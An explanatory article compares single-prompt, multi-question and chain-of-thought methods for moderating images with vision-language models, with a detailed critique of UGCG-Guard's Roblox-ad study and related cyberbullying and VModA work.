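# Asking a vision-language model several questions to moderate an image, compared with one yes-or-no question and with chain-of-thought reasoning

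## Three ways to ask a model whether an image is safe

Image moderation means checking pictures against rules about what a service may show. A social network checks what its users upload, and a company that runs an image generator checks each new picture before anyone sees it. Depending on the verdict, the service may remove the picture, cover it with a warning or pass it to a human reviewer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy.

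That definition includes the policy because the same image can be fine in one place and banned in another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy in force. For example, a medical education policy may permit nudity, while a strict family policy blocks it everywhere.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier is not given the policy and learns only whatever separates the two groups, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. It can also fail on pictures unlike its training examples, such as scenes between blocky game characters. *Moderating Illicit Online Image Promotion for Unsafe User-Generated Content Games* (Guo, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem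 with UGCG-Guard, a system for screening game advertisements.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text, so the policy can go into the prompt and be changed by editing a paragraph. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's image moderation model, which works this way. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for text, but runs a related internal model on the output of its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would shift more content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as built on large language models.

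Fixed classifiers are still in use. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning from a written policy takes more time and computation, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines.

### One image, one rule

In an invented screenshot from a building game, a blocky knight kneels on the grass with a white bandage round one forearm and a crumpled red banner lying nearby. An invented rule forbids images of a person or animal, real or drawn, with a bleeding open wound. The screenshot is allowed because it shows a bandage and a red banner, not an open wound or blood. Here are prompts a moderator might send with the screenshot and replies a VLM might give.

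| Method | Text sent with the image | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt probe | "Policy: the image must not show a person or animal, real or drawn, with an open wound that is bleeding. Does this image violate the policy? Answer Yes or No." | "No" |
| Multi-step questioning, query 1 | "This is a screenshot from a video game. Is there a person or animal in it? Answer Yes or No." | "Yes" |
| Multi-step questioning, query 2 | "This is a screenshot from a video game. Does any person or animal in it have an open wound? Answer Yes or No." | "No" |
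| Multi-step questioning, query 3 | "This is a screenshot from a video game. Is there blood in it? Answer Yes or No." | "Yes" |
| Chain-of-thought | "Policy: the image must not show a person or animal, real or drawn, with an open wound that is bleeding. Does this image violate the policy? Think step by step, then write Yes or No on the last line." | "A knight kneels on grass. A bandage covers its forearm, so I see no open wound. The red shape is a cloth banner, not blood. No" |

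The single-prompt probe is one question about whether the image is safe overall, which the model answers in one word without written reasoning. ShieldGemma 2's standard prompt is a longer version that gives the model the role of a policy expert, states the policy, asks whether the image violates it, and instructs the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No".

Multi-step questioning sends several separate queries about the same image. The sentence about the video game is a conditioning statement, which tells the model what kind of image it is. Query 1 is a gate question, so the system would have stopped there if the answer had been "No". Queries 2 and 3 are sub-questions, each about one visible fact. The answer to query 3 is wrong because the model mistook the banner for blood.

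Whether that mistake matters depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the separate answers into one verdict. The policy applies only when an image shows both a wound and blood, so its rule is "flag only if every answer is yes", and the screenshot passes. The rule "flag if any answer is yes" would flag it. An any-yes rule suits a policy that lists separate prohibitions. Song and colleagues use one to label their test images. Several models report facts about each image, written rules turn those facts into a block or a pass in each of seven categories, and one block makes the image unsafe.

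Policies with mixed logic need something in between. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a system that rewrites each rule as a precondition chain, a set of simple conditions joined by AND and OR. For the knight, the chain would be (person OR animal) AND open wound AND blood. But splitting a rule can lose part of its meaning. A picture with a dry wound on one character and a pool of blood under another meets all three conditions, even though nobody in it has a bleeding wound.

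In chain-of-thought (CoT), the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect the verdict, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies models as judges of text, distinguishes reasoning before the verdict, an explanation after it, and a verdict with no explanation. Papers do not always use the term this way. Guo and colleagues call UGCG-Guard's method chain-of-thought, but in their equations each question depends on the image and the conditioning statement and not on the earlier answers, so the method is multi-step questioning.

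### Questions that share a context

Two other forms are between these. The first puts several questions into one prompt. For the knight, a moderator would list the three sub-questions, add the question about the policy, and request four answers in one structured reply. Liu and colleagues use a template of this kind. It has numbered steps, each with its piece of policy, followed by a reply in JSON (a plain format of labelled fields) with one field per policy and one for the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues call this batched evaluation, unlike independent evaluation, which uses one call per criterion.

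Batching the questions saves calls, but the answers are no longer independent. A language model writes from left to right, so its answer about the wound can affect its later answer about blood. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give the usual reason for separating criteria, the halo effect: human raters let their impression of one quality affect their scores on the others, and other researchers have found related effects in language models. The joint prompt in *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, tells the model to keep each criterion from influencing the next. The model may not follow that instruction, whereas separate queries make the influence impossible.

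The second form is the follow-up, a new query in the same conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. After the mistaken "Yes" about blood, the moderator could ask where the blood is. The model might then identify the banner, or it might repeat its mistake and describe a bloodstain that does not exist. CLUE uses a follow-up for a simpler purpose. The model first reasons freely about a doubtful condition, and is then asked to condense the result into JSON.

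*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper on text questions, has names for the same split. In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a fresh context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers all the sub-questions in one go. In both methods the model makes up its own sub-questions and draws the final answer from them, whereas multi-step questioning supplies the questions and uses a fixed rule to reach the final answer.

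### From a reply to a verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict is to read the model's reply. To generate it, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then selects one. Suppose that for the single-prompt probe the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.50, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other openings such as "The". The most likely reply is "No", but the text alone doesn't show that the two probabilities were fairly close.

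The yes-probability keeps that information:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.50} = 0.375$$

The system flags the image if $s$ reaches a chosen threshold. At 0.5 the knight passes; at 0.3 the system flags it, wrongly. ShieldGemma 2 uses a slightly more general score,

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

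where $LL$ is the logarithm of the token's probability. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain yes-probability. A larger $T$ or $\alpha$ pulls scores towards one half: with $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the knight's 0.375 becomes 0.40.

The model leans towards "No" on some questions whatever the image, because the events they describe were rare in its training data. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore not neutral, and a threshold that works for "Is there a person or animal in it?" may be useless for a question about mortal injuries. Wang and colleagues give this bias as a reason to compare each score with the score that the same question gets when no image is attached.

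Written reasoning spoils the score in another way. By the time the model reaches its final "Yes" or "No", the reasoning has usually settled the matter, so the yes-probability bunches up near 0 or 1 and a threshold has little to work with. Liu and colleagues respond by sampling several reasonings $r$ for the same input $q$ and averaging:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid q) = \sum_r P(\text{Yes} \mid r, q)\, P(r \mid q)$$

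If four sampled reasonings about one image end with yes-probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, their average is about 0.74, so the one that reached the opposite answer lowers the score. This requires generating four times as much reasoning as sampling once.

### Counting the mistakes

Lowering a threshold catches more unsafe images but also flags more safe ones. The invented counts below are for a stream of 1,000 images, 50 of them unsafe, so the base rate (the share of images that are unsafe) is 5%.

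| Threshold | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 38 | 912 | 80% | 51% | 4% | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 4 | 95 | 855 | 92% | 33% | 10% | 0.48 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the system flags, which is 40 of 50 in the first row. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, 40 of 78. The false-positive rate is the share of safe images that the system flags by mistake, 38 of 950. On a social network, each of those 38 images may be one that someone had every right to post. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, name protection against such errors as one of the Board's long-standing concerns.

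F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is high only when both are high. Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, but it can be very misleading when few images are unsafe. Accuracy in the first row is 95.2%, while a system that never flagged anything would score 95.0%.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate. With the first row's recall and false-positive rate, precision would rise from 51% to 95% on a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe images. In real streams, unsafe images are much rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025 as 0.15% to 0.16%. Prevalence may differ from the share of uploads that are unsafe, but it is a rough guide. At a base rate of 0.15%, 100,000 images contain 150 unsafe ones. The same detector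 would catch 120 of them and also flag 3,994 safe images, for a precision of about 3%.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

If three careful sub-questions do better on the knight image than the bare question "Is this image unsafe?", the improvement may come from splitting the question or from the added criteria, since only the sub-questions specified that open wounds and blood were what counted. To credit the splitting, a comparison has to use the same written criteria, examples, threshold tuning, amount of computation and model for both methods.

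It is easy to overlook when the methods being compared receive different criteria. One baseline for CLUE is a question about whether the image contains anything "not appropriate for public viewing", without any of the written rules that CLUE receives. Wang and colleagues also run a baseline that puts all the rules in a single query, which is much closer to a fair comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch go further in their text experiments. They fixed the wording of the criteria before the runs, gave every judge the same wording, and did not add examples or adjust the text for any judge.

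Examples are sample cases with correct answers, placed in the prompt. They can help a model judge borderline cases, so a method that includes them has an advantage unrelated to how the questions are set up. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same 14 example questions for every method that needed examples. They also compared their reasoning methods mainly with a plain prompt that had examples, rather than one without.

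Tuning is harder to equalise because multi-step questioning has more to tune, including a threshold for each sub-question and the rule for combining the answers. If a researcher tunes all of these on labelled images but leaves the single-prompt probe's threshold at 0.5, part of any gain comes from the tuning. The probe's threshold should be tuned on the same labelled images, and the final test should use different ones. Fixing one kind of error and comparing the other also helps, as Liu and colleagues do when they report recall at 90% precision.

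Six queries also use more computation than one. A fair comparison would give the single-question method a similar computing budget, spent on rewordings of the question or on several sampled chains of reasoning, and average the scores. The number of queries is only a rough measure of computation. ShieldGemma 2's developers recommend caching when checking one image against several policies, because the image and most of the prompt stay the same and need not be reprocessed. A long chain of thought can also use more computation than several one-word answers.

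All three methods should use the same model version and settings. The reasoning setting needs particular care because many current models reason before answering unless the user turns this off, so even a prompt that requests one word may produce hidden chain-of-thought. Rao and Callison-Burch did not specify a reasoning effort in their main runs, and later found that the vendors' default was medium for two of their three language-model judges.

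## UGCG-Guard: screening game advertisements with a fixed list of questions

Guo and colleagues built UGCG-Guard (UGCG stands for "user-generated content game") to catch pictures that advertise unsafe games on Roblox, a platform where users make games for one another. In December 2022, 45% of Roblox's users were under 13. The advertisements appear on social networks such as X, Reddit and Discord. Of 500 that the researchers picked at random, 97.8% were plain screenshots from a game. UGCG-Guard would put a warning on these advertisements rather than delete them.

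UGCG-Guard screens advertisements for games, not the games themselves. Roblox (2026) describes its own newer system, which checks games in real time because players can combine approved avatars, clothing and movements into something that breaks the rules. Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026) reports that this system judges whole scenes and that Roblox shuts down about 5,000 game servers a day as a result.

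### Pictures that existing detectors missed

To collect test images, Guo and colleagues took keywords from 7,081 reviews of Roblox that parents and children had posted on Common Sense Media. They turned the keywords into hashtags and downloaded 29,858 images posted on X under those hashtags from 2020 to 2022. They took a random 4,000 of these and removed the small, unclear and irrelevant ones, which left 2,924. Three of the researchers labelled 1,621 images as sexually explicit, 202 as violent and 1,101 as safe. The share of unsafe images, 62%, is far higher than in an ordinary stream because many of the hashtags were sexual or violent.

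They then ran five existing detectors on three sets of 1,000 sexually explicit images. The detectors caught 88% to 98% of the photographs of people and 81% to 99% of the anime drawings. On the Roblox images, Clarifai and Yahoo's Open NSFW caught 13%, Microsoft Azure 15%, Amazon Rekognition 17% and Google Vision AI 67%. These rates depend on fixed cut-offs (0.5 for the detectors that give a score), and a lower cut-off might have caught more. The test contained no safe images, so it could not measure how many of them a lower cut-off would wrongly flag.

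Guo and colleagues say the detectors did poorly because they learned from people and anime characters, which blocky avatars don't resemble. Three standard object detectors had the same trouble, finding a person in at least 97% of the photographs but in only 3% to 18% of the Roblox images. The avatars' appearance can't be the full explanation, though, because Google's unsafe-image detector flagged 67% of the Roblox images even though its object detector found a person in only 12.8%.

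### From the image to the verdict

UGCG-Guard replaces the trained detector with a general VLM and a fixed list of questions. Most of the experiments used the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, an open VLM from 2023.

| Step | Content | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning statement | "This is an image generated from a role-playing game." | Goes with every question |
| Gate question (Q1) | "Are there any characters or avatars in this image?" | "No" lets the image pass at once |
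| Q2A | Are the characters naked? | "Yes" flags the image |
| Q2B | Are private parts exposed? | "Yes" flags the image |
| Q2C | Are the characters engaged in sexual activity? | "Yes" flags the image |
| Q3A | Is a knife, gun or other deadly weapon visible? | "Yes" flags the image |
| Q3B | Are the characters engaged in violence such as murder, suicide or torture? | "Yes" flags the image |
| Q4 | Are the characters engaged in any other harmful activity? | "Yes" flags the image |

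In the paper's formulas, the answer to each question is

$$A_q = \arg\max_{a}\; p(a \mid X_C,\, q)$$

where $X_C$ is the image together with the conditioning statement, $q$ is one question, and $A_q$ is the most probable answer. Earlier answers are not among the inputs, so the paper's "chain-of-thought" is really a set of separate queries. One "yes" to any of the six content questions makes the image unsafe. The published algorithm asks all six even after a "yes", so an image that gets through the gate takes seven queries.

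### Results on 2,924 images

For comparison, the same model was also run with a single prompt that asks whether the image is unsafe and adds that an unsafe image may contain graphic violence, pornography, profanity, nudity, slurs or other disturbing matter. A third condition kept the six content questions but dropped the conditioning statement and the gate.

| Method, all on InstructBLIP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (derived) |
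|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt probe | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 9% |
| Six questions, no statement or gate | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 12% |
| Full UGCG-Guard | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 3% |

Guo and colleagues do not give false-positive rates, but the class counts are enough to work them out. Recall times the 1,823 unsafe images gives the number caught, and precision then gives the number of safe images flagged along with them:

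$$\text{safe images flagged} = \text{unsafe images caught} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

- Probe: 0.42 × 1,823 = 766 caught, and 766 × 0.12 / 0.88 = 104 safe images flagged. 104 / 1,101 is about 9%.
- Six questions alone: 0.74 × 1,823 = 1,349 caught, and 1,349 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 133 flagged, about 12%.
- Full system: 0.91 × 1,823 = 1,659 caught, and 1,659 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 34 flagged, about 3%.

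The published scores have only two decimals, so the last rate could be anywhere from 2% to 4%. At a base rate of 1%, a rate of 3% would lower the full system's precision from 0.98 to about 0.23.

Going from the probe to six questions raised recall by 32 points and false positives by about 3. Some of that increase would be expected from giving the model six chances to answer "yes" instead of one. The full system, however, reduced both missed detections and false positives, and extra chances to answer "yes" can't explain the drop in false positives.

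The same table gives Google Vision AI a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.65. F1 for a single class always lies between precision and recall, but 0.65 is below both, so these figures are probably averages over the safe and unsafe classes. The InstructBLIP figures fit the unsafe class alone, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

### How much the clearer criteria explain

The probe had a disadvantage apart from being a single question. Its definition of "unsafe" comes from Wikipedia's article on not-safe-for-work material, whereas the six questions nearly repeat the codebook the researchers used to label the images. A picture of an avatar holding a sword meets the codebook's weapons criterion, which question Q3A covers. The probe mentions only "graphic violence", and a model could reasonably answer that a sword is not graphic violence.

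This can explain only a small part of the gap. The probe missed 1,057 unsafe images, and only 202 images in the whole collection were violent, so at least 855 of the misses were sexually explicit. The probe's definition named nudity and pornography but did not state that the nudity of a blocky avatar counts. The questions about "characters or avatars" make this fairly clear.

The researchers also wrote the questions after labelling all 2,924 images, then tested the questions on the same images. The risk of overfitting is smaller than with a trained classifier because they did not fit any parameters to the data, but labelling the images would have shown them what to ask about.

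A fairer baseline would be a single prompt containing the conditioning statement, all six criteria and a request for one verdict. Guo and colleagues do not report testing this baseline on InstructBLIP.

### The statement and the gate

Adding the statement and the gate together raised recall from 0.74 to 0.91 and cut the false-positive rate from about 12% to 3%. The ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute) removed both at once, so it does not directly show which helped.

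A gate that stops the process can only prevent flags, so it can't help the system catch an unsafe image that the six questions would have missed. If the queries really were separate, the rise in recall, some 310 more unsafe images, must have come from the sentence about the role-playing game. The drop in false positives could have come from either the sentence or the gate, because the gate would, for example, pass a picture of an empty room with a rifle on the wall before the model reached the weapons question. A run with the sentence but no gate would show how much each contributed.

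Guo and colleagues think the statement narrows the model's "search space" to knowledge about games. That is plausible, but they did not try other sentences. Doing so would have shown whether "This is a cartoon" works as well, or whether a false statement such as "This is a photograph" makes the model's answers worse.

The researchers removed by hand every image that did not come from such games, so the prompt's statement that the image came from a role-playing game was true, or close to it, for the whole test. If a social network used UGCG-Guard on all uploads, the statement would be false for images such as holiday photographs. To avoid this, the network would need an earlier step to recognise game screenshots, and that step would make its own mistakes.

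### One content question against three

Another ablation varied the three sexual-content questions on 1,000 sexually explicit Roblox images, and kept the statement and the gate throughout.

| Content questions asked | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Nudity (Q2A) | 86.5% |
| Exposed private parts (Q2B) | 56.6% |
| Sexual activity (Q2C) | 42.0% |
| Q2A and Q2B | 94.6% |
| Q2A and Q2C | 93.3% |
| Q2B and Q2C | 73.3% |
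| All three | 98.2% |

(On a conference poster, Guo and colleagues give 74.6% for Q2A and Q2B together. That must be a misprint, since Q2A alone flags 86.5% and another question can't lower the total.)

Every image in this test was unsafe, so adding a question could only raise the detection rate or leave it unchanged. Even an irrelevant question, such as "Is there anything red in this image?", would have raised it. Guo and colleagues take the table as evidence that the questions work well together, but whether Q2B and Q2C are worth including depends on how many safe images they flag, which this test didn't measure.

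The table is more useful for comparison with the single-prompt probe, which caught 766 unsafe images in the main test. Even if all of them were sexually explicit, that is 47% of the 1,621 sexually explicit images. With the statement and the gate in place, the nudity question alone flagged 86.5%, and the other two questions brought the total to 98.2%. So at least three quarters of the improvement in recall on these images came before any second content question, from telling the model what kind of picture it was given and asking something specific about the characters. The gate was an extra query, but it was a filter, so it could not have added detections. The comparison doesn't show how often the nudity question alone would flag safe images.

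UGCG-Guard also appears to miss most violent images, a weakness that the overall recall hides. If it catches 98.2% of all 1,621 sexually explicit images, or 1,592, then only 67 of the roughly 1,659 unsafe images it caught were violent. That is about a third of the 202 violent images. This estimate assumes that the 1,000 randomly chosen images were typical of the rest and that both tests used the same settings. Guo and colleagues give no separate result for violence. Their printed formula for the verdict leaves out both violence answers and includes the answer to a question that does not exist. This is probably a slip, but a program that followed the formula literally would do badly on violent images.

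### Two rates of 98.2%

UGCG-Guard found a character in 98.2% of 1,000 sexually explicit Roblox images in the comparison with object detectors. Its final detection rate in the ablation, on 1,000 images of the same kind, was also 98.2%.

The match could be real. If 982 images passed the gate and the three content questions flagged all of them, then all 18 misses happened at the gate, and the only way to catch more would be to change or remove it. The researchers had checked by hand that each image in the character test contained a human-like figure, so a perfect gate would have let them all through.

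Both tables may instead contain the same measurement. The paper describes the character test as measuring the response to "question Q2", although the question about characters is Q1. If the researchers did count the answers to the Q2 questions, the gate's pass rate is unknown, but it is unclear from the paper whether they did. The paper also doesn't report how often the gate stops a safe image, which determines how many queries it saves.

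### Reddit, Discord and twenty edited pictures

Guo and colleagues also collected 112 images from Reddit and 210 from Discord, and ran the system on them with both InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. This is the closest the paper comes to a test on fresh data. The last column is calculated from the class counts, as before.

| Source | Model | Accuracy | Recall | Safe images flagged (derived) |
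|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (79 unsafe, 33 safe) | InstructBLIP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 3 of 33 |
| Reddit | GPT-4V | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0 of 33 |
| Discord (92 unsafe, 118 safe) | InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.98 | 12 of 118 |
| Discord | GPT-4V | 0.90 | 0.79 | 2 of 118 |

With InstructBLIP, recall was at or above its level in the main test, but the false-positive rate was about 10% (15 of 151 safe images), compared with 3% before. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the 3% partly reflects the particular images the researchers used to develop the questions.

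With the same list of questions, GPT-4V showed the opposite pattern, flagging almost no safe images but missing about a fifth of the unsafe ones. The balance between the two errors therefore depends on the model as well as the questions, and anyone who uses the list with a new model has to measure both errors again. Guo and colleagues present the GPT-4V results as evidence that the framework generalises. The results compare well with those of Google Vision AI, whose recall was 0.59 on Reddit and 0.74 on Discord. But GPT-4V was not tested with a single question, and, as a stronger model, it might have done nearly as well that way.

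The last experiment compared UGCG-Guard with a conventional image classifier that the researchers trained on 80% of their labelled images. On unaltered images, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.90, not far below UGCG-Guard. The researchers then removed the sensitive regions from 20 unsafe images, making "safe" the correct answer. UGCG-Guard labelled 18 of them safe, while the classifier still flagged all 20.

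The classifier had evidently learned to respond to something other than the explicit content, perhaps colours or typical scenery. Twenty images is a small sample, but a contrast of 18 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports using a VLM with a written description of what to look for. It doesn't show that asking several questions helps, because nobody tested the single-prompt probe on the edited images.

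### The released code uses one prompt

The code that accompanies the paper differs from the formulas. UBSec's *Illicit Online Image Promotion for UGCGs Moderation*, the project's code page, gives a single prompt that contains the conditioning statement, the gate question, all six content questions and the any-yes rule, and ends by telling the model to give its label directly. This is one query with detailed criteria rather than multi-step questioning or chain-of-thought, because the model doesn't write down answers to the individual questions. CactiLab's *Illicit Online Image Promotion for UGCGs Moderation*, another version of the page, has nearly the same prompt but tells the model to answer yes or no to each question before giving the label, so the answers share a context.

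Both pages warn that the labelling step may not work well on InstructBLIP, and advise users to remove it and work out the verdict themselves. Guo, Utkarsh and colleagues (2024), in *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, likewise provide separate scripts for rerunning the experiments on InstructBLIP and on OpenAI's GPT models. With the InstructBLIP script, the user reads the separate answers and applies the any-yes rule. The GPT script leads to accuracy scores without that step. They expect an accuracy of about 94% from either.

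The GPT script may send the single prompt from the code page. The appendix allows 1.5 hours for the GPT run, or less than two seconds per image over the whole dataset, so seven calls made one after another would have to take about a quarter of a second each. The run costs about $10, or a third of a cent per image. The running time suggests a single prompt but doesn't prove it, since the calls could run in parallel. If the script does send one prompt, it is close to the missing baseline, with the full criteria in one query, and it does as well as the separate questions did on InstructBLIP. That would be a reason to doubt that a capable model needs the questions one at a time, although the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ as well as the number of prompts.

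### Replication and a later system

UBSec's page carries a "reproduced" badge from the conference where the paper appeared. According to *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, this badge means that independent evaluators reproduced a paper's key claims using the researchers' own materials. USENIX (2024) awarded it to 98 of the 141 papers whose materials its committee examined that year. The UGCG-Guard researchers submitted only their main result for checking, on their own images and labels, and did not include the ablations.

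Nobody seems to have published results for these questions on a model from 2025 or 2026. The gains may be smaller on a current model, because the largest ones came from helping InstructBLIP identify what an image showed, and it may recognise a Roblox avatar without that help.

The closest follow-up is *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a moderation system that borrows the idea of conditioning. Its system prompt contains the type of image and the rule, for example that a "school scene" must not show bullying. The system then checks the text in the image, the whole picture and enlarged regions of it. If it finds no violation, the VLM describes the objects, then their actions, then any symbolism, and checks each description against the rule. A separate language model makes a final check of all the text. The system labels the image unsafe if any stage finds a violation.

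They did not test it on Roblox images, but they did compare it with direct queries to the same models. These are the accuracies on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images:

| Model | Direct query | Full VModA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.927 | 0.985 |
| LLaVA | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| MiniCPM-V | 0.490 | 0.962 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.492 | 0.909 |

The two very large gains, for MiniCPM-V and DeepSeek-VL, come mostly from reducing refusals. When asked directly, these models often declined to judge the picture, which accounted for 77% and 71% of their errors, respectively. VModA samples ten replies to a question and has a second model combine the usable ones. LLaVA, which rarely refused, gained less than one point. GPT-4o never refused and gained about six points, though its published precision and recall, both 0.967, would imply an accuracy of 0.967 on two classes of equal size, and so a gain of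 four points. These small gains also reflect sharper images, enlarged regions, repeated sampling and the second model, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the sequence of questions.

Bao and colleagues measured the value of each stage by the unsafe images it caught that earlier stages had missed. On two collections of memes, the description stages and the final check supplied between 27.8% and 88.8% of the detections. Like the question ablation for UGCG-Guard, this measure is flawed because it leaves out the false alarms that each stage adds. Another of their tests gives some idea of the false alarms. Among protest photographs with a violence score of zero, the commercial detectors flagged at most 3.8%, VModA with GPT-4o flagged 8%, and VModA with LLaVA flagged 30.4%. Bao and colleagues found that some of these pictures contained aggressive text or racist symbols, which the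 violence scores did not measure, so not all of those flags were mistakes.

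## Cyberbullying images: five questions inside one prompt

The prompt on UGCG-Guard's code page puts all its questions into a single query. Three of UGCG-Guard's developers also worked on *Detecting Cyberbullying in Visual Content* (Mu, Cong and colleagues, 2024), which tested a similar layout on pictures that someone might send to bully another person. The researchers used one prompt to have GPT-4 write answers to five questions about each picture and then give a verdict. Accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.50 for a plain yes-or-no question.

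Mu and colleagues call this chain-of-thought. The name fits here, unlike in UGCG-Guard, because GPT-4 draws the overall conclusion from the five answers itself, without a formula to combine them.

### Five visual factors

The pictures, their labels and the five factors come from *Towards Understanding and Detecting Cyberbullying in Real-world Images*, by Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021). They took search words from 265 stories by people who had been bullied online, collected pictures from search engines and social networks, and paid crowd workers to label 19,300 of them. Bullying was defined as "an act of online aggression carried out through images". Three workers judged each picture, and the majority vote labelled 4,719 as bullying and 14,581 as not bullying.

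Five factors separated the two groups:

| Factor | What it covers | Share of bullying pictures | Share of other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose | A person facing the viewer | 76.9% | 31.4% |
| Facial expression | Mostly joy, which can be mocking | 11.4% (joy) | 6.0% (joy) |
| Gesture | Any hand gesture | 50.6% | 10.8% |
| Weapons | A gun, knife or similar object | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| Social issue | Anti-LGBT or racist symbols | 0.5% | 0.0% |

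The combination of factors matters more than any one factor. Mu and colleagues give the example of a demeaning gesture, which is bullying when a person makes it at the camera but not when it appears as an abstract drawing. Vishwamitra and colleagues showed 99 people two pictures of someone with a weapon. Of those who saw bullying in the picture where the person aimed at the viewer, 85% gave the pose as a reason. When the person faced away, 72% saw no bullying.

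Neither of the simple aggregation rules would work on these factors. "Flag if any answer is yes" would flag at least 31% of the harmless pictures, because that many show someone facing the viewer. "Flag only if every answer is yes" would catch at most 0.5% of the bullying ones. A chain such as facing the viewer AND (offensive gesture OR weapon) would do better, though it would miss hostile symbols in pictures without a person. Mu and colleagues could have applied a rule like this to GPT-4's written answers with little extra work and compared the results with GPT-4's own verdicts, but they report only the verdicts.

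### The prompt and its second look at the hands

The structured prompt begins with ten example pictures. Each comes with labels for the factors, an analysis of how they relate to one another, and an explanation of how they affect the verdict. GPT-4 then has to answer these questions about the new picture:

1. What is the person's body pose?
2. What is their facial expression?
3. Are there any hand gestures? If GPT-4 has not found a "loser" sign, middle finger, thumbs down or finger gun, it must look again for those four, paying attention to which fingers are extended.
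4. Are there weapons or other dangerous objects, or depictions of suicide?
5. Does the picture relate to a social issue?

Mu and colleagues added the second look because GPT-4 was weakest on gestures. Three of the researchers had answered similar questions about the test pictures. GPT-4's answers matched theirs for 92% of body poses, 90% of facial expressions, 95% of weapons and 100% of social issues, but only 67% of gestures.

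The 95% accuracy for weapons doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 can recognise a gun. If weapons were as common in the test set as in the full collection, about 5.5% of the test pictures showed one, and a model that always answered "no weapon" would have scored 94.5%. Vishwamitra and colleagues counted weapons with an automatic detector, so the true share may be higher. The perfect score on social issues has the same problem if such pictures were as rare in the test set as in the full collection.

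The second look raised accuracy on the four listed gestures from 0.79 to 0.88. The design is sensible because it adds work only where GPT-4 may have missed a detail. But only the follow-up names the four gestures, so part of the gain may come from telling GPT-4 what to look for, which the original gesture question could have done just as well.

A follow-up question asked only when the model finds nothing can correct misses but not false alarms. It may even add false alarms, because its wording implies that there is something to find. Mu and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate or a final verdict score without it. They also describe the trigger in two ways. In the text, GPT-4 looks again only if it found no gesture at all, but under the printed prompt it would also look again after finding a harmless victory sign.

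A fixed list is also limited because gestures mean different things in different countries. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 25 gestures across 85 countries. The "OK" sign can be homophobic in Turkey and crossed fingers can offend in Vietnam, but neither is among the four gestures on the list.

### Why the plain question caught almost nothing

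The main test used 1,000 bullying and 1,000 other pictures. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Plain question with a definition | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00 | under 1% |
| Plain question with ten labelled examples | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 12% |
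| Structured prompt | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2% |
| Earlier trained classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | not comparable |

(The 0.51 for the definition must be a slip or come from a slightly different set of pictures. With recall that low and equal classes, accuracy can't exceed about 0.50.)

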